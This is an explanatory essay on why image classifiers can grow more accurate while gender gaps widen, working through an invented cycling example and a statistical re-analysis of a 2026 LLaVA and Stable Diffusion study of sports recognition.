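# Why image recognition can become more accurate and less fair at the same time

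## The claim and the terms it needs

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as cycling, cooking or dancing. Developers usually judge it by the share of pictures it labels correctly. Researchers who study fairness in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples, also compare how well it works for different groups of people. A classifier can become more accurate overall while the gap between groups grows. For example, a change can improve its accuracy for both men and women but still widen men's lead over women.

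Suppose a company tests its classifier on 1,000 photographs, of which 160 show a man cycling and 40 show a woman cycling. The old version labels 128 of the men and 30 of the women as cycling, and gets 642 of the other 800 photographs right. A new version labels 152 of the men and 34 of the women as cycling, and again gets 642 of the other 800 right.

*Overall accuracy* is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly, whoever is in them. Here it rises from 80.0% to 82.8%. The *success rate* for a category is the share of images in that category that the model identifies correctly (also called recall or true positive rate). For cycling, it rises from 80% to 95% for men and from 75% to 85% for women. The *gender gap* is the men's success rate minus the women's, in percentage points. It doubles from 5 to 10.

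A success rate counts misses but not false alarms. A model that labeled every picture "cycling" would be useless, yet it would score 100% on cycling for both genders, with no gap. So the success rate is informative only alongside a measure that also counts false alarms, such as overall accuracy.

Something similar to the invented case has happened with real photographs. Dogan, Weiss and colleagues reported in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) that, after a change to the pictures but not to the model that labelled them, recognition of sports improved for both genders while the gap in men's favour grew from about 4 to about 8 points.

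Any such count depends on *perceived gender*, the gender that an annotator or a model assigns to a pictured person, which may differ from that person's own. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) describes PHASE, a collection of web photographs in which three paid workers labelled each person as man, woman or unsure. The workers saw only a crop of the person, so that the setting could not sway them, and in the training part of the collection all three agreed on the person's apparent gender 92.5% of the time. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021) had annotators choose between predominantly feminine, predominantly masculine and unknown, with no non-binary option, because nobody can tell a person's gender identity from a picture. A gender gap in image recognition is therefore a gap between people who looked like men and people who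 looked like women to the annotator or model that labelled them.

### How a classifier learns, and how a model can label without lessons

A classifier is in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers. Developers feed it pictures whose categories they already know, measure how wrong its answers are (the "loss"), and have a computer adjust the numbers repeatedly to reduce the loss. They then test it on pictures they held back. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, on its page *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, sums up the method as one trick in which developers split the data in two, do anything they like with the training set, and rank models on the test set.

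What the computer usually minimises is the mean loss over all training examples, with no term for groups. This is *average-loss training*, or empirical risk minimisation. If group $k$ supplies a share $\alpha_k$ of the examples and has mean loss $R_k$, the quantity to be made small is

$$R = \sum_k \alpha_k R_k .$$

With men in 80% of the cycling pictures, the cycling part of the sum is 0.8 times the men's loss plus 0.2 times the women's, so cutting the men's loss by a given amount lowers the sum four times as much as cutting the women's by the same amount. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) observe in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* that smaller groups contribute less to this sum and so tend to have higher loss. Their recurring example is a speech recogniser that works well overall but badly for people with minority accents. The sum depends only on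 the pictures, and women can easily be a minority of the pictures in a category even though they are not a minority of the population.

A *fairness constraint* is a condition on group results that developers impose when training a model or choosing between finished ones. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defines an exact version, "equalized odds", which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. Looser versions set a maximum gap. If the cycling company had set a maximum gap of 5 points, it could have kept the old version but would have had to reject the new one, even though the new one is better for women.

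Vision-language models learn from images with accompanying text, and they can sort pictures into categories they weren't trained to sort, an ability called zero-shot classification. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, the best-known early example, along with its training set of 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers and a phrase into another list of the same length. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) explains that, to classify a picture, a user puts each label into a template such as "A photo of a {label}", and CLIP picks the label whose list points in the direction closest to the picture's.

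Other models reply in words. Dogan and colleagues gave one called LLaVA-NeXT a picture and a list of activities (sports, eating, posing, transportation and so on), asked it to describe what the people were doing in terms of one of them, and took the activity word in the reply as the prediction. Both kinds of model are trained on whatever sports pictures came with the web text, rather than on a set labelled "sports", so the proportion of men in those pictures depends on what was on the web.

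### Three patterns behind a wider gap

"Accuracy went up and fairness went down" can describe quite different events. In the cycling test, the new version labelled 28 more pictures correctly. The table shows different ways to divide this same gain.

| | Men found (of 160) | Women found (of 40) | Gender gap (points) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 128 (80.0%) | 30 (75.0%) | 5.0 | 80.0% |
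| Both gain, men more | 152 (95.0%) | 34 (85.0%) | 10.0 | 82.8% |
| Men gain, women stand still | 156 (97.5%) | 30 (75.0%) | 22.5 | 82.8% |
| Men gain, women lose | 158 (98.8%) | 28 (70.0%) | 28.8 | 82.8% |
| Both gain, women more | 149 (93.1%) | 37 (92.5%) | 0.6 | 82.8% |

Three of the four possible new versions widen the gap, but only one makes the system less accurate for women. In *Positive-Sum Fairness*, a paper on medical imaging, Belhadj, Park and colleagues (2024) think this difference is the one that matters. They count a wider gap as harmless if performance rose and no group became worse off, even if one group gained less than another or gained nothing.

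Their own experiment, on chest X-rays, produced a case. A classifier that received the patient's recorded race along with the image did better than the baseline at detecting lung lesions in every racial group, and the distance between the best- and worst-served groups grew. Another version, whose training discouraged it from using racial information in the image, narrowed the distance for lung lesions and left at least one group worse off than the baseline had. (A gap can also close purely because the better-served group loses, which is the "levelling down" of *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023).)

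"Harmless" is a strong word for this, as Belhadj and colleagues partly concede. Their criterion compares a model only with its predecessor, and it may steer effort toward large groups, because their gains add most to the total. In the cycling example, 24 of the 28 extra correct answers were for men. No woman is worse off than before, but someone who thinks a product should serve its users equally well has grounds for complaint.

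### Two claims that resemble this one

That a model *has* a gap is a weaker claim, and a much more common finding. The old cycling classifier already had one. A single gap is also hard to interpret, because it may come from the pictures. If photographers tended to take women cyclists from further away, a classifier that was equally good with both genders at any given distance would still miss more of the women. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows theoretically that, in some simple cases, a difference in performance follows directly from a third factor being distributed differently across the groups. As a remedy, it investigates reweighting the test to control for that factor. The claim that accuracy gains can widen gaps concerns a change between two measurements. If both use the same photographs, distance alone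 cannot make the gap grow, although an improvement that only works on close-ups could. If the photographs change, a change in the gap is as hard to interpret as a single gap.

The stronger claim that accuracy and fairness must always conflict is false. A classifier that makes no mistakes has a success rate of 100% for everyone, so its gap is zero. Even when a classifier is far from perfect, the gap in men's favour cannot exceed the women's failure rate. The new cycling classifier already has a 95% success rate for men, so further improvement for men can widen the gap by at most 5 points.

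In property tax assessment, accuracy and fairness have almost always improved together. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied the United States, where local officials estimate each home's value and tax it accordingly. Fairness here means that cheap homes are not taxed at a higher rate than expensive ones. The researchers used data on 26 million sales to simulate valuation models, then added more property characteristics to the models. Accuracy improved in most cases, and gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time.

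The reason is specific to valuing homes. An official with little information about a home tends to guess something near the local average, which overvalues cheap homes and undervalues expensive ones, so the missing information causes both the error and the unfairness. Smith and colleagues also state when a conflict between accuracy and fairness is unavoidable. It happens when the most accurate model errs more for some groups than for others and nobody can raise its accuracy for the worst-off group, so the only way to make the groups equal is to make the model worse for the rest. The claim about widening gaps does not depend on whether image recognition is near that point, because a company can widen a gap by a careless improvement when a better one was available.

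### The argument in four premises

The case that better recognition can favour men goes like this:

1. The training images for the category mostly show men.
2. Average-loss training fits those images best, or comes to rely on cues that accompany men.
3. An improvement can therefore help men more than women.
4. Overall accuracy does not show how the gain was divided.

The first two premises offer a cause, and they could be false even if the rest are true. A gap might double for reasons unrelated to the make-up of the training data, and then the claim would be true but this explanation of it would be wrong.

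Sports is a *male-coded category*, meaning one that people stereotypically associate with men and mostly illustrate with them. The stereotype doesn't show how many men and women appear in a model's training images, so annotators have to count them. If they found about as many women as men in the sports images, the argument would fail for sports. With web-scale data, they can only count a sample. Garcia and colleagues labelled people in 18,889 images from a collection of about 3.3 million.

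The premise about training could hold by either of two routes, and each would need its own refutation. The first depends on how many examples come from each group. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) illustrates it with university admissions. Suppose applicants in the majority hire tutors, sit the SAT exam several times and report only their best score, while applicants in the minority do not. The same score then means different things in the two groups, and a classifier that ignores group membership and cannot fit both will fit the majority. The argument depends on the classifier being unable to fit both. If cycling looks the same whoever is on the bicycle, one rule works for everybody, and pictures of men also teach the model to recognise women cycling. The essay *How big data is unfair*, on downes.ca, likewise notes that additional samples may benefit both groups if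 they form one homogeneous population. If a model trained mostly on pictures of men did equally well on comparable pictures of women, that would refute this half of the premise.

The other route is through *shortcut cues*, features that often accompany a label in the training data without defining it, such as a stadium or a man's haircut for "sports". Researchers test for this by altering the cue and leaving the activity unchanged. If success rates don't change when they blur the hair or replace the background, the model was not relying on either. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) reports a related finding, that models can amplify the gender bias of their training data, meaning they link gender and label more strongly than the data do.

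The word "can" makes the third premise easy to establish and hard to refute. One sound case is enough to support it, and there is already one for world regions. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) found that, in one of two photo collections, models improved almost twice as fast on household objects from Europe as on those from Africa. To refute the premise for gender, someone would have to show that improvements to models with mostly male training data never favour men. A more realistic finding is that they seldom do, which would leave the premise true but much less interesting. The word "therefore" can be challenged separately, since men might gain more only because the errors on men's pictures in a particular test happened to be easier to fix.

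The premise about overall accuracy follows from arithmetic. The success rate for all cycling pictures is 0.8 times the men's rate plus 0.2 times the women's, and one equation cannot determine two unknowns, which is why four rows of the table share the figure 82.8%. The premise would fail only in special cases, for instance if the test pictures showed only one gender or the model got everything right. Otherwise, evaluators have to report the results for each group separately, a practice called *disaggregated evaluation*. For the cycling classifier, this means publishing two more numbers, 95% and 85%. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues for the practice in public rankings of language models.

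## The 2026 experiment on recognising sports

The sports result comes from a study by Dogan and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of Cambridge. They studied what happens to the people in pictures when one AI model describes a picture, a second model generates a new picture from the description, and the cycle repeats. They mainly asked whether the people would drift toward stereotypes and which parts of a picture the describing model relied on. Their third question, the only one about recognition, was whether a model identifies activities and emotions equally well for men and women after such a loop.

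### From photograph to generated picture

For sports, the procedure had four steps:

1. The researchers gave a photograph to LLaVA-NeXT and asked it to describe the person's activity in at most 50 to 60 words, ignoring everything else.
2. They passed the description to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a model that turns text into pictures, which generated a new picture.
3. They showed LLaVA the photograph and the generated picture separately. Each time it had to pick one of eleven options: nine named activities, "other" and "unsure".
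4. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the activity that human annotators had assigned to the original photograph.

For a photograph of a man serving on a tennis court, LLaVA might write that a person is playing tennis and swinging a racket overhead, and Stable Diffusion would then generate a tennis player from that description. The vast majority of descriptions used gender-neutral words like "person" and "they", even when the person in the picture clearly looked male or female. So the new player's gender usually depended on what Stable Diffusion had learned to associate with the rest of the description.

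The loop can run any number of times, but Dogan and colleagues ran it once per photograph because in trial runs the descriptions and pictures changed little from one round to the next. Those trials all used emotions, so they don't show how quickly pictures of activities stop changing much.

The sports photographs come from PHASE, a collection of web pictures that Garcia and colleagues paid workers to label. The workers judged gender from a crop of the person, but activity from the whole picture with a box around the person. They agreed less about activity than about gender. In the training set, all three workers chose the same activity for 61.8% of people, and at least two did for 95.3%. The majority's choice became the label, so for some "sports" photographs one worker had chosen another category. That category could plausibly be "posing", for instance when a footballer stands still for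 the camera. Sports and posing are also the two activities in which men and women in PHASE differ most. Workers chose "sports" for 26.9% of the men and 5.1% of the women, and "posing" for 21% of the men and 42.8% of the women.

For emotions, Dogan and colleagues used PHASE and a second test set called RAF-DB. Li, Deng and Du (2017) built RAF-DB, described in *Reliable Crowdsourcing and Deep Locality-Preserving Learning for Expression Recognition in the Wild*, from 29,672 faces on the photo-sharing site Flickr, which they found by searching for words such as "giggle", "rage" and "terrified". They trained 315 students and university staff for an hour to sort the faces into seven emotions. About 40 people labelled each face, and the team used a statistical procedure to exclude unreliable labellers. They also labelled gender by hand, recording 52% of the faces as female, 43% as male and 5% as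 unsure. RAF-DB shows faces in close-up with little of their surroundings, whereas PHASE shows whole scenes.

### Sports and three other categories

LLaVA recognised sports more often in the generated pictures than in the photographs, and the improvement was larger for men.

| | Men recognised | Women recognised | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 2,277 of 3,223 (70.65%) | 220 of 330 (66.67%) | 3.98 |
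| Generated pictures | 2,408 of 2,865 (84.05%) | 538 of 711 (75.67%) | 8.38 |

The overall success rate rose from 70.3% to 82.4%. It rose more for men (13.4 points) than for women (9.0 points).

The gap doubled, but the change amounts to only about 31 pictures. If the gap had stayed at 4 points, LLaVA would have recognised about 569 of the 711 women in the generated pictures, and it recognised 538. Dogan and colleagues tested whether gender and the loop each affected success, but not whether the gap had changed.

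They published the same figures for one other activity, helping and caring, and for two emotions. In the table below, a negative gap means that women had the higher success rate.

| Category and test set | Men, before → after | Women, before → after | Gender gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring (PHASE) | 43.8% → 48.1% | 32.3% → 70.3% | 11.5 → −22.1 |
| Happiness (PHASE) | 76.6% → 76.4% | 87.6% → 81.2% | −11.0 → −4.9 |
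| Happiness (RAF-DB) | 82.7% → 46.8% | 84.7% → 53.4% | −1.9 → −6.5 |
| Anger (PHASE) | 39.6% → 37.9% | 31.4% → 36.0% | 8.2 → 1.9 |
| Anger (RAF-DB) | 67.8% → 71.0% | 60.9% → 63.6% | 6.9 → 7.4 |

Dogan and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of gender. For caring, a lead for men turned into a lead for women twice as large, but each percentage in that comparison is based on between 27 and 37 pictures.

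The figures for happiness are based on thousands of pictures, and the gap between women and men narrowed in PHASE but widened in RAF-DB. In PHASE, the women's lead shrank from 11 points to 5. The men's rate hardly changed, so the gap narrowed almost entirely because LLaVA did worse on women, which is levelling down. In RAF-DB, LLaVA identified 84% of the happy faces in the photographs but only 53% of those in the generated pictures. Recognition fell sharply for both women and men, yet the women's lead grew from 2 points to 6.5, which shows that a gap can also widen when accuracy falls.

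For anger, the researchers found no significant effect of gender or of the loop in either test set. In RAF-DB, the success rate rose for men and for women but fell overall, from 450 of 687 faces to 445 of 687, because women made up 34% of the angry faces in the photographs and 84% in the generated pictures. LLaVA had a lower success rate on angry women than on angry men in both sets, so the larger share of women lowered the overall rate. When the mix of people changes this much, the change in the overall rate is a poor guide to how either group fared.

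Sports is the only clear case among the six comparisons of better recognition with a wider gap. Anger in RAF-DB shows a faint version of this pattern within each gender, but the gap there grew by only half a point. We can't tell from one clear case how often the pattern occurs, particularly as Dogan and colleagues picked these four categories because earlier research had linked them to gender stereotypes. They did not publish success rates for the other seven activities in PHASE.

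### The explanation that Dogan and colleagues offer

Dogan and colleagues suggest that LLaVA may do better on the generated pictures because it recognises stereotypical sports settings more easily, and that men dominate such settings in existing datasets. On this view, the loop turns an untidy photograph into a more typical sports picture, with a proper pitch and a crowd. They conclude that optimising for performance without explicit fairness constraints "does not guarantee equitable outcomes".

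Dogan and colleagues raise this explanation in their discussion but do not test it. Other work makes part of it plausible. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes a study by Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau in which an image generator and an image describer worked from each other's output for many rounds. However varied the starting prompts, the pictures soon converged on a few generic themes, such as grand buildings and pastoral landscapes. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer* adds that the same thing happened with four different generators and four different describers. Hintze attributes much of this to the models' training pictures, which have in common whatever people like to photograph. But the pictures in that study took around 100 rounds to become consistent, and Dogan and colleagues ran only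 one round. A single round may push pictures in the same direction, though presumably not as far.

Even if the generated pictures have more typical settings, that alone would not widen the gap, because a pitch and a crowd in the background should help LLaVA recognise sport as much for women as for men. For the explanation to work, either the generated women must appear in less typical settings than the generated men, or LLaVA must be less likely to answer "sports" when the person in a typical setting is a woman. Dogan and colleagues give no figures on either point. They report that the generated sports pictures contained more women than the photographs did, which they note runs against the stereotype, so if the loop makes sports pictures more stereotypical, it does so only in their settings.

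Their other evidence about what LLaVA relies on is a set of saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each patch of a picture contributed to a particular word in the answer, here the word for the chosen activity. The researchers averaged the values within four regions of each picture and scaled them to add up to 1, so a model that relied equally on all four would score 0.25 on each. For sports, the scores were 0.273 for the body, 0.269 for the background, 0.231 for the hair and 0.227 for the face. The background does matter, but only slightly more than the hair, which should be irrelevant to whether someone is playing a sport. The values also varied widely between pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.170 for the background. More importantly, the averages combine men and women, and there are no separate ones for photographs and generated pictures, so they can't show that LLaVA relied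 on the background more after the loop, or more for men.

### What got better

The experiment changed only the pictures and optimised nothing, so it is not an example of the conclusion about optimising for performance, though that conclusion is sound as general advice. The experiment resembles giving a class two exams and finding that marks are higher on the second, especially for the boys. The higher marks are evidence about the second exam, and perhaps about the class, but no student has improved.

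The sports result is closer to what happens when a company feeds the output of one AI system into another, the use that originally worried Dogan and colleagues. It does not show that training a better classifier widens the gap. That matters for the argument about mostly male training images, which concerns what happens when developers improve a model.

LLaVA failed on 1,056 of the photographs but only 630 of the generated pictures, so at least 426 photographs must have gone from a wrong answer to a right one. Each generated picture was based on LLaVA's own description of the photograph. In those cases, LLaVA had therefore described the activity well enough for Stable Diffusion to produce a recognisable sports picture, even though it gave the wrong answer when asked to choose from the list. It may have detected the athlete but answered "posing", or used none of the listed words. Some of the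 improvement may therefore come from making borderline photographs less ambiguous rather than from making sports easier to see.

The scoring has a related weakness. A generated picture has no true label, so Dogan and colleagues gave it the label of its source photograph. They report no separate check that the generated pictures show sports. For example, the PHASE workers might have labelled a photograph of a substitute on the bench "sports". If LLaVA described a person sitting down, Stable Diffusion would generate a person sitting down, and LLaVA would then answer "other". That answer would be right for the generated picture but would count as a failure. The "after" success rate therefore depends both on whether the sport was still visible after the photograph was turned into text and back into a picture, and on whether LLaVA recognised what remained of it.

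The paper measures accuracy only on pictures that started as sports photographs, so its figure leaves out false alarms. The generated pictures of dancers and commuters may also have looked more like sports to LLaVA. The researchers put pictures of all nine activities through the loop, but they do not report how many pictures of the other activities LLaVA mistook for sports.

The paper also calls the gap in success rates "demographic parity", but the term usually means that a model gives a label equally often to each group, whether or not the label is right. On a test that contains only sports pictures, the gap in parity equals the gap in success rates, because every answer of "sports" is correct. On PHASE as a whole, a flawless classifier would answer "sports" for 26.9% of the men and 5.1% of the women, so it would have a large gap in demographic parity and no gap in success rates.

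### The women in the generated pictures

Women made up 9.3% of the people in the sports photographs and 19.9% of those in the generated pictures. The two success rates for women were therefore measured on different sets of people, and the published statistics are enough to calculate how different those sets are.

Let $b$ be the number of photographs of men that came out of the loop as pictures of women, and $c$ the number that went the other way. Dogan and colleagues report two statistics that depend on these numbers. One comes from the Stuart–Maxwell test, which checks whether the overall split between men and women changed. With two groups it reduces to

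$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = 206.80 .$$

The other is Cohen's kappa, which measures how often the gender stayed the same, relative to what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = 0.2644 .$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pictures that kept their gender, equal to $1 - (b+c)/3553$, and $p_e$ is the share that would have kept it if the genders before and after were unrelated. The photographs showed 3,223 men and 330 women, and the number of women rose. The values that reproduce both statistics to the last published digit are $b = 516$ and $c = 146$.

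So 516 of the 700 women in these generated pictures (74%) began as photographs of men, and 146 of the 330 photographed women (44%) came out as men. (The results table has 711 women after the loop. The other 11 apparently came from photographs without a clear gender label.) Only 184 pictures showed a woman before and after. The rise in the women's success rate from 66.67% to 75.67% is therefore mostly a comparison between scenes that had women in them and different scenes that originally had men.

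The gap doubled after this shuffling. If men had an advantage in the photographs because their scenes were easier to recognise, reassigning people to scenes at random should have narrowed the gap by spreading that advantage more evenly. Unless the change is due to chance, some difference associated with gender in the generated pictures must have made the women's pictures harder for LLaVA. That difference could have entered at any of several points.

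LLaVA might be worse at recognising sports when the image shows a woman. This interpretation would matter most for fairness in image recognition, and it is the closest to the explanation from Dogan and colleagues.

But the difference might lie in the generated pictures. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compares generated images of people in various jobs, made once as a man and once as a woman from the same random starting point. In its examples, the man does the job and the woman poses for the camera. If Stable Diffusion does the same with sport, it will show a man hitting the ball and a woman smiling with a racket in her hand. "Posing" is one of LLaVA's eleven options, so LLaVA could describe such pictures correctly and the women's success rate would still drop. The difference is only about 31 pictures, so this would not need to happen often. However, *Strike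 a POSE* is about jobs, and Dogan and colleagues do not report which wrong answers LLaVA gave, so their paper does not show whether LLaVA chose "posing" more often for women.

A third possibility is that Stable Diffusion tends to generate a woman when the description is vague, and may be more likely to generate a man when it describes strenuous play. In several of the other categories, the loop sharply increased the share of women, from 22.8% to 66.2% for dance and music, which suggests that the model often generates a woman when the text has little detail. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used gender-neutral prompts about everyday life and found that generators mostly showed men in scenes of technical or physical labour. If "a person stands on a field" tends to produce a woman and "a player slides into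 second base" tends to produce a man, then the pictures of women will be harder to recognise as sports for reasons unrelated to how LLaVA treats women.

The last possibility is that the way people were labelled as male or female may have widened the gap. Dogan and colleagues had too many generated pictures to label by hand, so they asked LLaVA to choose between "male", "female" and "unsure" for each person. The photographs kept their labels from the PHASE workers, who saw only a crop, whereas LLaVA saw the whole picture. If a stadium in the background makes LLaVA more likely to answer "male", more of the most recognisable sports pictures will be counted as pictures of men, and the gap will widen even if the pictures of men and women are equally easy to recognise. The paper does not compare LLaVA's gender answers with human ones.

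The people in the generated sports pictures also looked younger than those in the photographs. A younger group of women might play different sports or include more children, and the success rates do not account for these differences.

A few more measurements would separate these possibilities. People could look at the 711 generated pictures of women and a sample of those of men, and record the person's gender and whether the picture shows sports. This would take much less work than labelling the loop's whole output, and it would reveal both errors in LLaVA's gender answers and pictures in which women are only posing. Researchers could also generate both a man and a woman from each description, as Chakraborty and colleagues did for jobs. Each scene would then appear once with each gender, which would remove the effect of vague descriptions. If LLaVA still recognised sports less often in the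 women's pictures, and human viewers did not, the problem would lie in LLaVA. As a safeguard for future systems, Dogan and colleagues recommend keeping a small, balanced test set with versions of each picture in which the hair, face or background is blurred, but they did not use one here. Their code is public, so other researchers could run these checks on the same photographs.

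## How to tell whether a gap has widened, and whether that is unfair

LLaVA's gender gap for sports doubled when measured as a difference in percentage points. It grew by different amounts on other scales, and some changes widen a gap on one scale but narrow it on another.

### Four ways to compare two success rates

One can also measure the gap by dividing the two success rates instead of subtracting them. The men's success rate was 1.06 times the women's before the loop and 1.11 times afterwards. Dividing the error rates is just as reasonable, since users notice failures. LLaVA failed on 33.3% of the photographed women and 29.4% of the photographed men, a ratio of 1.14. In the generated pictures it failed on 24.3% of the women and 16.0% of the men, a ratio of 1.53.

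Statisticians often use *odds*, the number of successes per failure. LLaVA recognised 2,277 photographed men and missed 946, so its odds for men were 2.41. Its odds for photographed women were 2.00, so the odds for men were 1.20 times as high. After the loop, the odds were 5.27 for men and 3.11 for women, a ratio of 1.69.

| Scale | Photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Men's success rate minus women's | 3.98 points | 8.38 points |
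| Men's success rate divided by women's | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| Women's error rate divided by men's | 1.14 | 1.53 |
| Men's odds divided by women's | 1.20 | 1.69 |

All four measures rose, but the growth looks trivial in the ratio of success rates and serious in the ratio of error rates. The ratio of error rates reflects the extra failures on women. If LLaVA had failed on women only as often as on men, it would have missed 97 photographed women instead of 110, and 113 generated women instead of 173. The extra failures made up 12% of its failures on photographed women and 34% of its failures on generated women.

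Health inequality researchers have argued about these scales for decades. Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007), in *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, give an example from Brazil, where poor women were over 20 times more likely than rich women to give birth without a skilled attendant. In the same data, rich women were only 1.38 times more likely to have an attendant, because most births had one.

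Which group shows the larger change can also depend on the scale. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan simulate a company that tests whether mentoring stops people quitting. Mentoring cuts quitting from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The drop is larger for on-site workers in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but larger for remote workers relative to their original risk (76% against 30%). Rohrer and Arslan think the right scale depends on the decision. A company that wants to keep as many people as possible this year should mentor the on-site workers, because that prevents more resignations.

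When errors are rare, as in face recognition, a gap measured in percentage points can hide a large difference between groups. *FRTE Demographics*, a page of test results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers programs set so that they wrongly match two different people about 3 times in 100,000. If one group had a wrong-match rate of 0.001% and another had a rate of 0.01%, the second group's rate would be ten times as high, but the gap would be only 0.009 percentage points. NIST therefore lists the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's.

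Ratios also cause problems when errors are rare. In *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) tested a difference-based measure and a ratio-based measure on 126 face recognition programs and found both hard to interpret. They also want a measure to work when a group has no errors, which becomes more likely as testers divide people into smaller groups. A ratio then requires dividing by zero. In *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) prefers ratios but sets a minimum for the denominator, so that an increase from one error in a million to five doesn't count as a fivefold injustice.

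Sports recognition is far from that range, so either kind of measure is usable. The choice between them is partly moral, as *When the technical is also normative* argues about health. It means deciding which kind of improvement leaves inequality unchanged. A difference stays the same if all success rates rise by the same number of points, while a ratio stays the same if they all rise by the same proportion.

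When both groups improve, there is always some scale on which the gap between them shrinks, because part of the old gap lies below the new one. In the photographs, the gap runs from 66.7% to 70.6%, and in the generated pictures it runs from 75.7% to 84.0%. Someone who thought a point of progress around 68% mattered far more than a point around 80% could stretch the lower part of the scale and conclude that the gap had shrunk. A gap widens on every scale only if one group gains and the other stands still or loses, as in two of the four new versions of the cycling classifier. The sports gap did widen on all four of the usual scales, which is about the strongest evidence of a widening gap that a result can provide when both groups gain.

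### Could the change be chance?

Dogan and colleagues did test their sports results, with the regression

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta_0\,[\text{after the loop}] + \beta_1\,[\text{woman}],$$

where $P$ is the probability of a correct answer and each bracket equals 1 if the description is true and 0 if not. They found that both the loop and gender had significant effects, with men's odds of success 1.47 times women's. But the model contains a single number for gender, $\beta_1$, which has to serve for the photographs and the generated pictures alike. The 1.47 is a compromise between the actual 1.20 and 1.69. To ask whether the advantage changed, the regression would need a further term, $\beta_2\,[\text{after the loop}]\,[\text{woman}]$, and Dogan and colleagues did not include one.

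The published counts are enough for a rough test. The calculation below is an original one and does not appear in their paper. It treats every picture as independent of every other. In percentage points, the change in the gap is

$$D = (0.8405 - 0.7567) - (0.7065 - 0.6667) = 0.0440 .$$

Each success rate $p$, measured on $n$ pictures, has a variance of about $p(1-p)/n$, and the four variances add up. In the order photographed men, photographed women, generated men and generated women, this gives a standard error of

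$$\sqrt{0.000064 + 0.000673 + 0.000047 + 0.000259} = 0.0323 .$$

The change is therefore $z = 0.0440/0.0323 \approx 1.4$ standard errors from zero. If the true gap had not changed, chance alone would produce a change at least this large about 17% of the time ($p \approx 0.17$). The 95% confidence interval runs from a gap that narrowed by 1.9 points to one that widened by 10.7.

On the odds scale, the change is the difference between the logarithms of the two odds advantages, and its variance is the sum of the reciprocals of the eight counts:

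$$D = \ln 1.694 - \ln 1.204 = 0.342, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2277}+\tfrac{1}{946}+\tfrac{1}{220}+\tfrac{1}{110}+\tfrac{1}{2408}+\tfrac{1}{457}+\tfrac{1}{538}+\tfrac{1}{173}} = 0.159 .$$

Now $z$ is about 2.1 and $p$ is about 0.03. The missing $\beta_2$ would have provided the same test. Similar calculations give $p \approx 0.01$ for the ratio of error rates and $p \approx 0.31$ for the ratio of success rates.

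Whether the change is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold therefore depends on the scale, and a researcher who chose the scale after seeing the results could have reported either conclusion. The lower $p$-values are also weaker evidence than they appear, because sports is one of six comparisons in the paper. If no gap had changed in any of six independent comparisons, there would still be a 17% chance of at least one $p$-value of 0.03 or below. The same calculation gives much stronger evidence of a change for happiness in PHASE, where the gap narrowed and $z$ is about 4 in percentage points and 5 in log odds.

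Testing the two sports gaps separately does not show whether the gap grew. The 8.4-point gap in the generated pictures is almost certainly real ($z \approx 4.8$), while the 4.0-point gap in the photographs could easily be chance ($z \approx 1.5$). But the photographs include only 330 women, so the sample may have understated a true gap of 7 or 8 points.

Those 330 women account for almost two thirds of the variance in the test in percentage points, so generating more pictures would help only a little. A firm answer would require more photographs of women playing sport. This is a general difficulty with male-coded categories, because when the test pictures include few women, a gap has to be large, or grow a lot, before anyone can be confident about it.

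The pictures are not independent, because each generated picture comes from one photograph, and an easy photograph will probably lead to an easy generated picture. A better test would draw photographs at random with replacement, keep each one with its generated picture, recompute the change in the gap, and repeat this thousands of times. This test needs the result for each picture, but the published table gives only totals. The pairing may matter less than it seems, because the loop changed the gender of so many people. Even if success before and after were perfectly correlated, $z$ for the change in percentage points would rise only to about 1.6.

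### A gap that must rise and then fall

A model that gets every picture wrong has no gender gap in accuracy, and neither does one that gets every picture right. If a model improves from the first state to the second and is more accurate on pictures of men than of women at some point along the way, the gap must grow at some stage and shrink at another, whatever the developers do about fairness.

The shape is easiest to see if men's advantage never changes. Let the men's log odds, the logarithm of their odds, always exceed the women's by 0.5, so that the men's odds are always 1.65 times the women's. If $w$ is the women's success rate and $m$ the men's, then

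$$\ln\frac{m}{1-m} = \ln\frac{w}{1-w} + 0.5 .$$

| Women's success rate | Men's success rate | Gender gap (points) | Women's error rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.5% | 5.5 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 | 1.32 |
| 80% | 86.8% | 6.8 | 1.52 |
| 95% | 96.9% | 1.9 | 1.62 |

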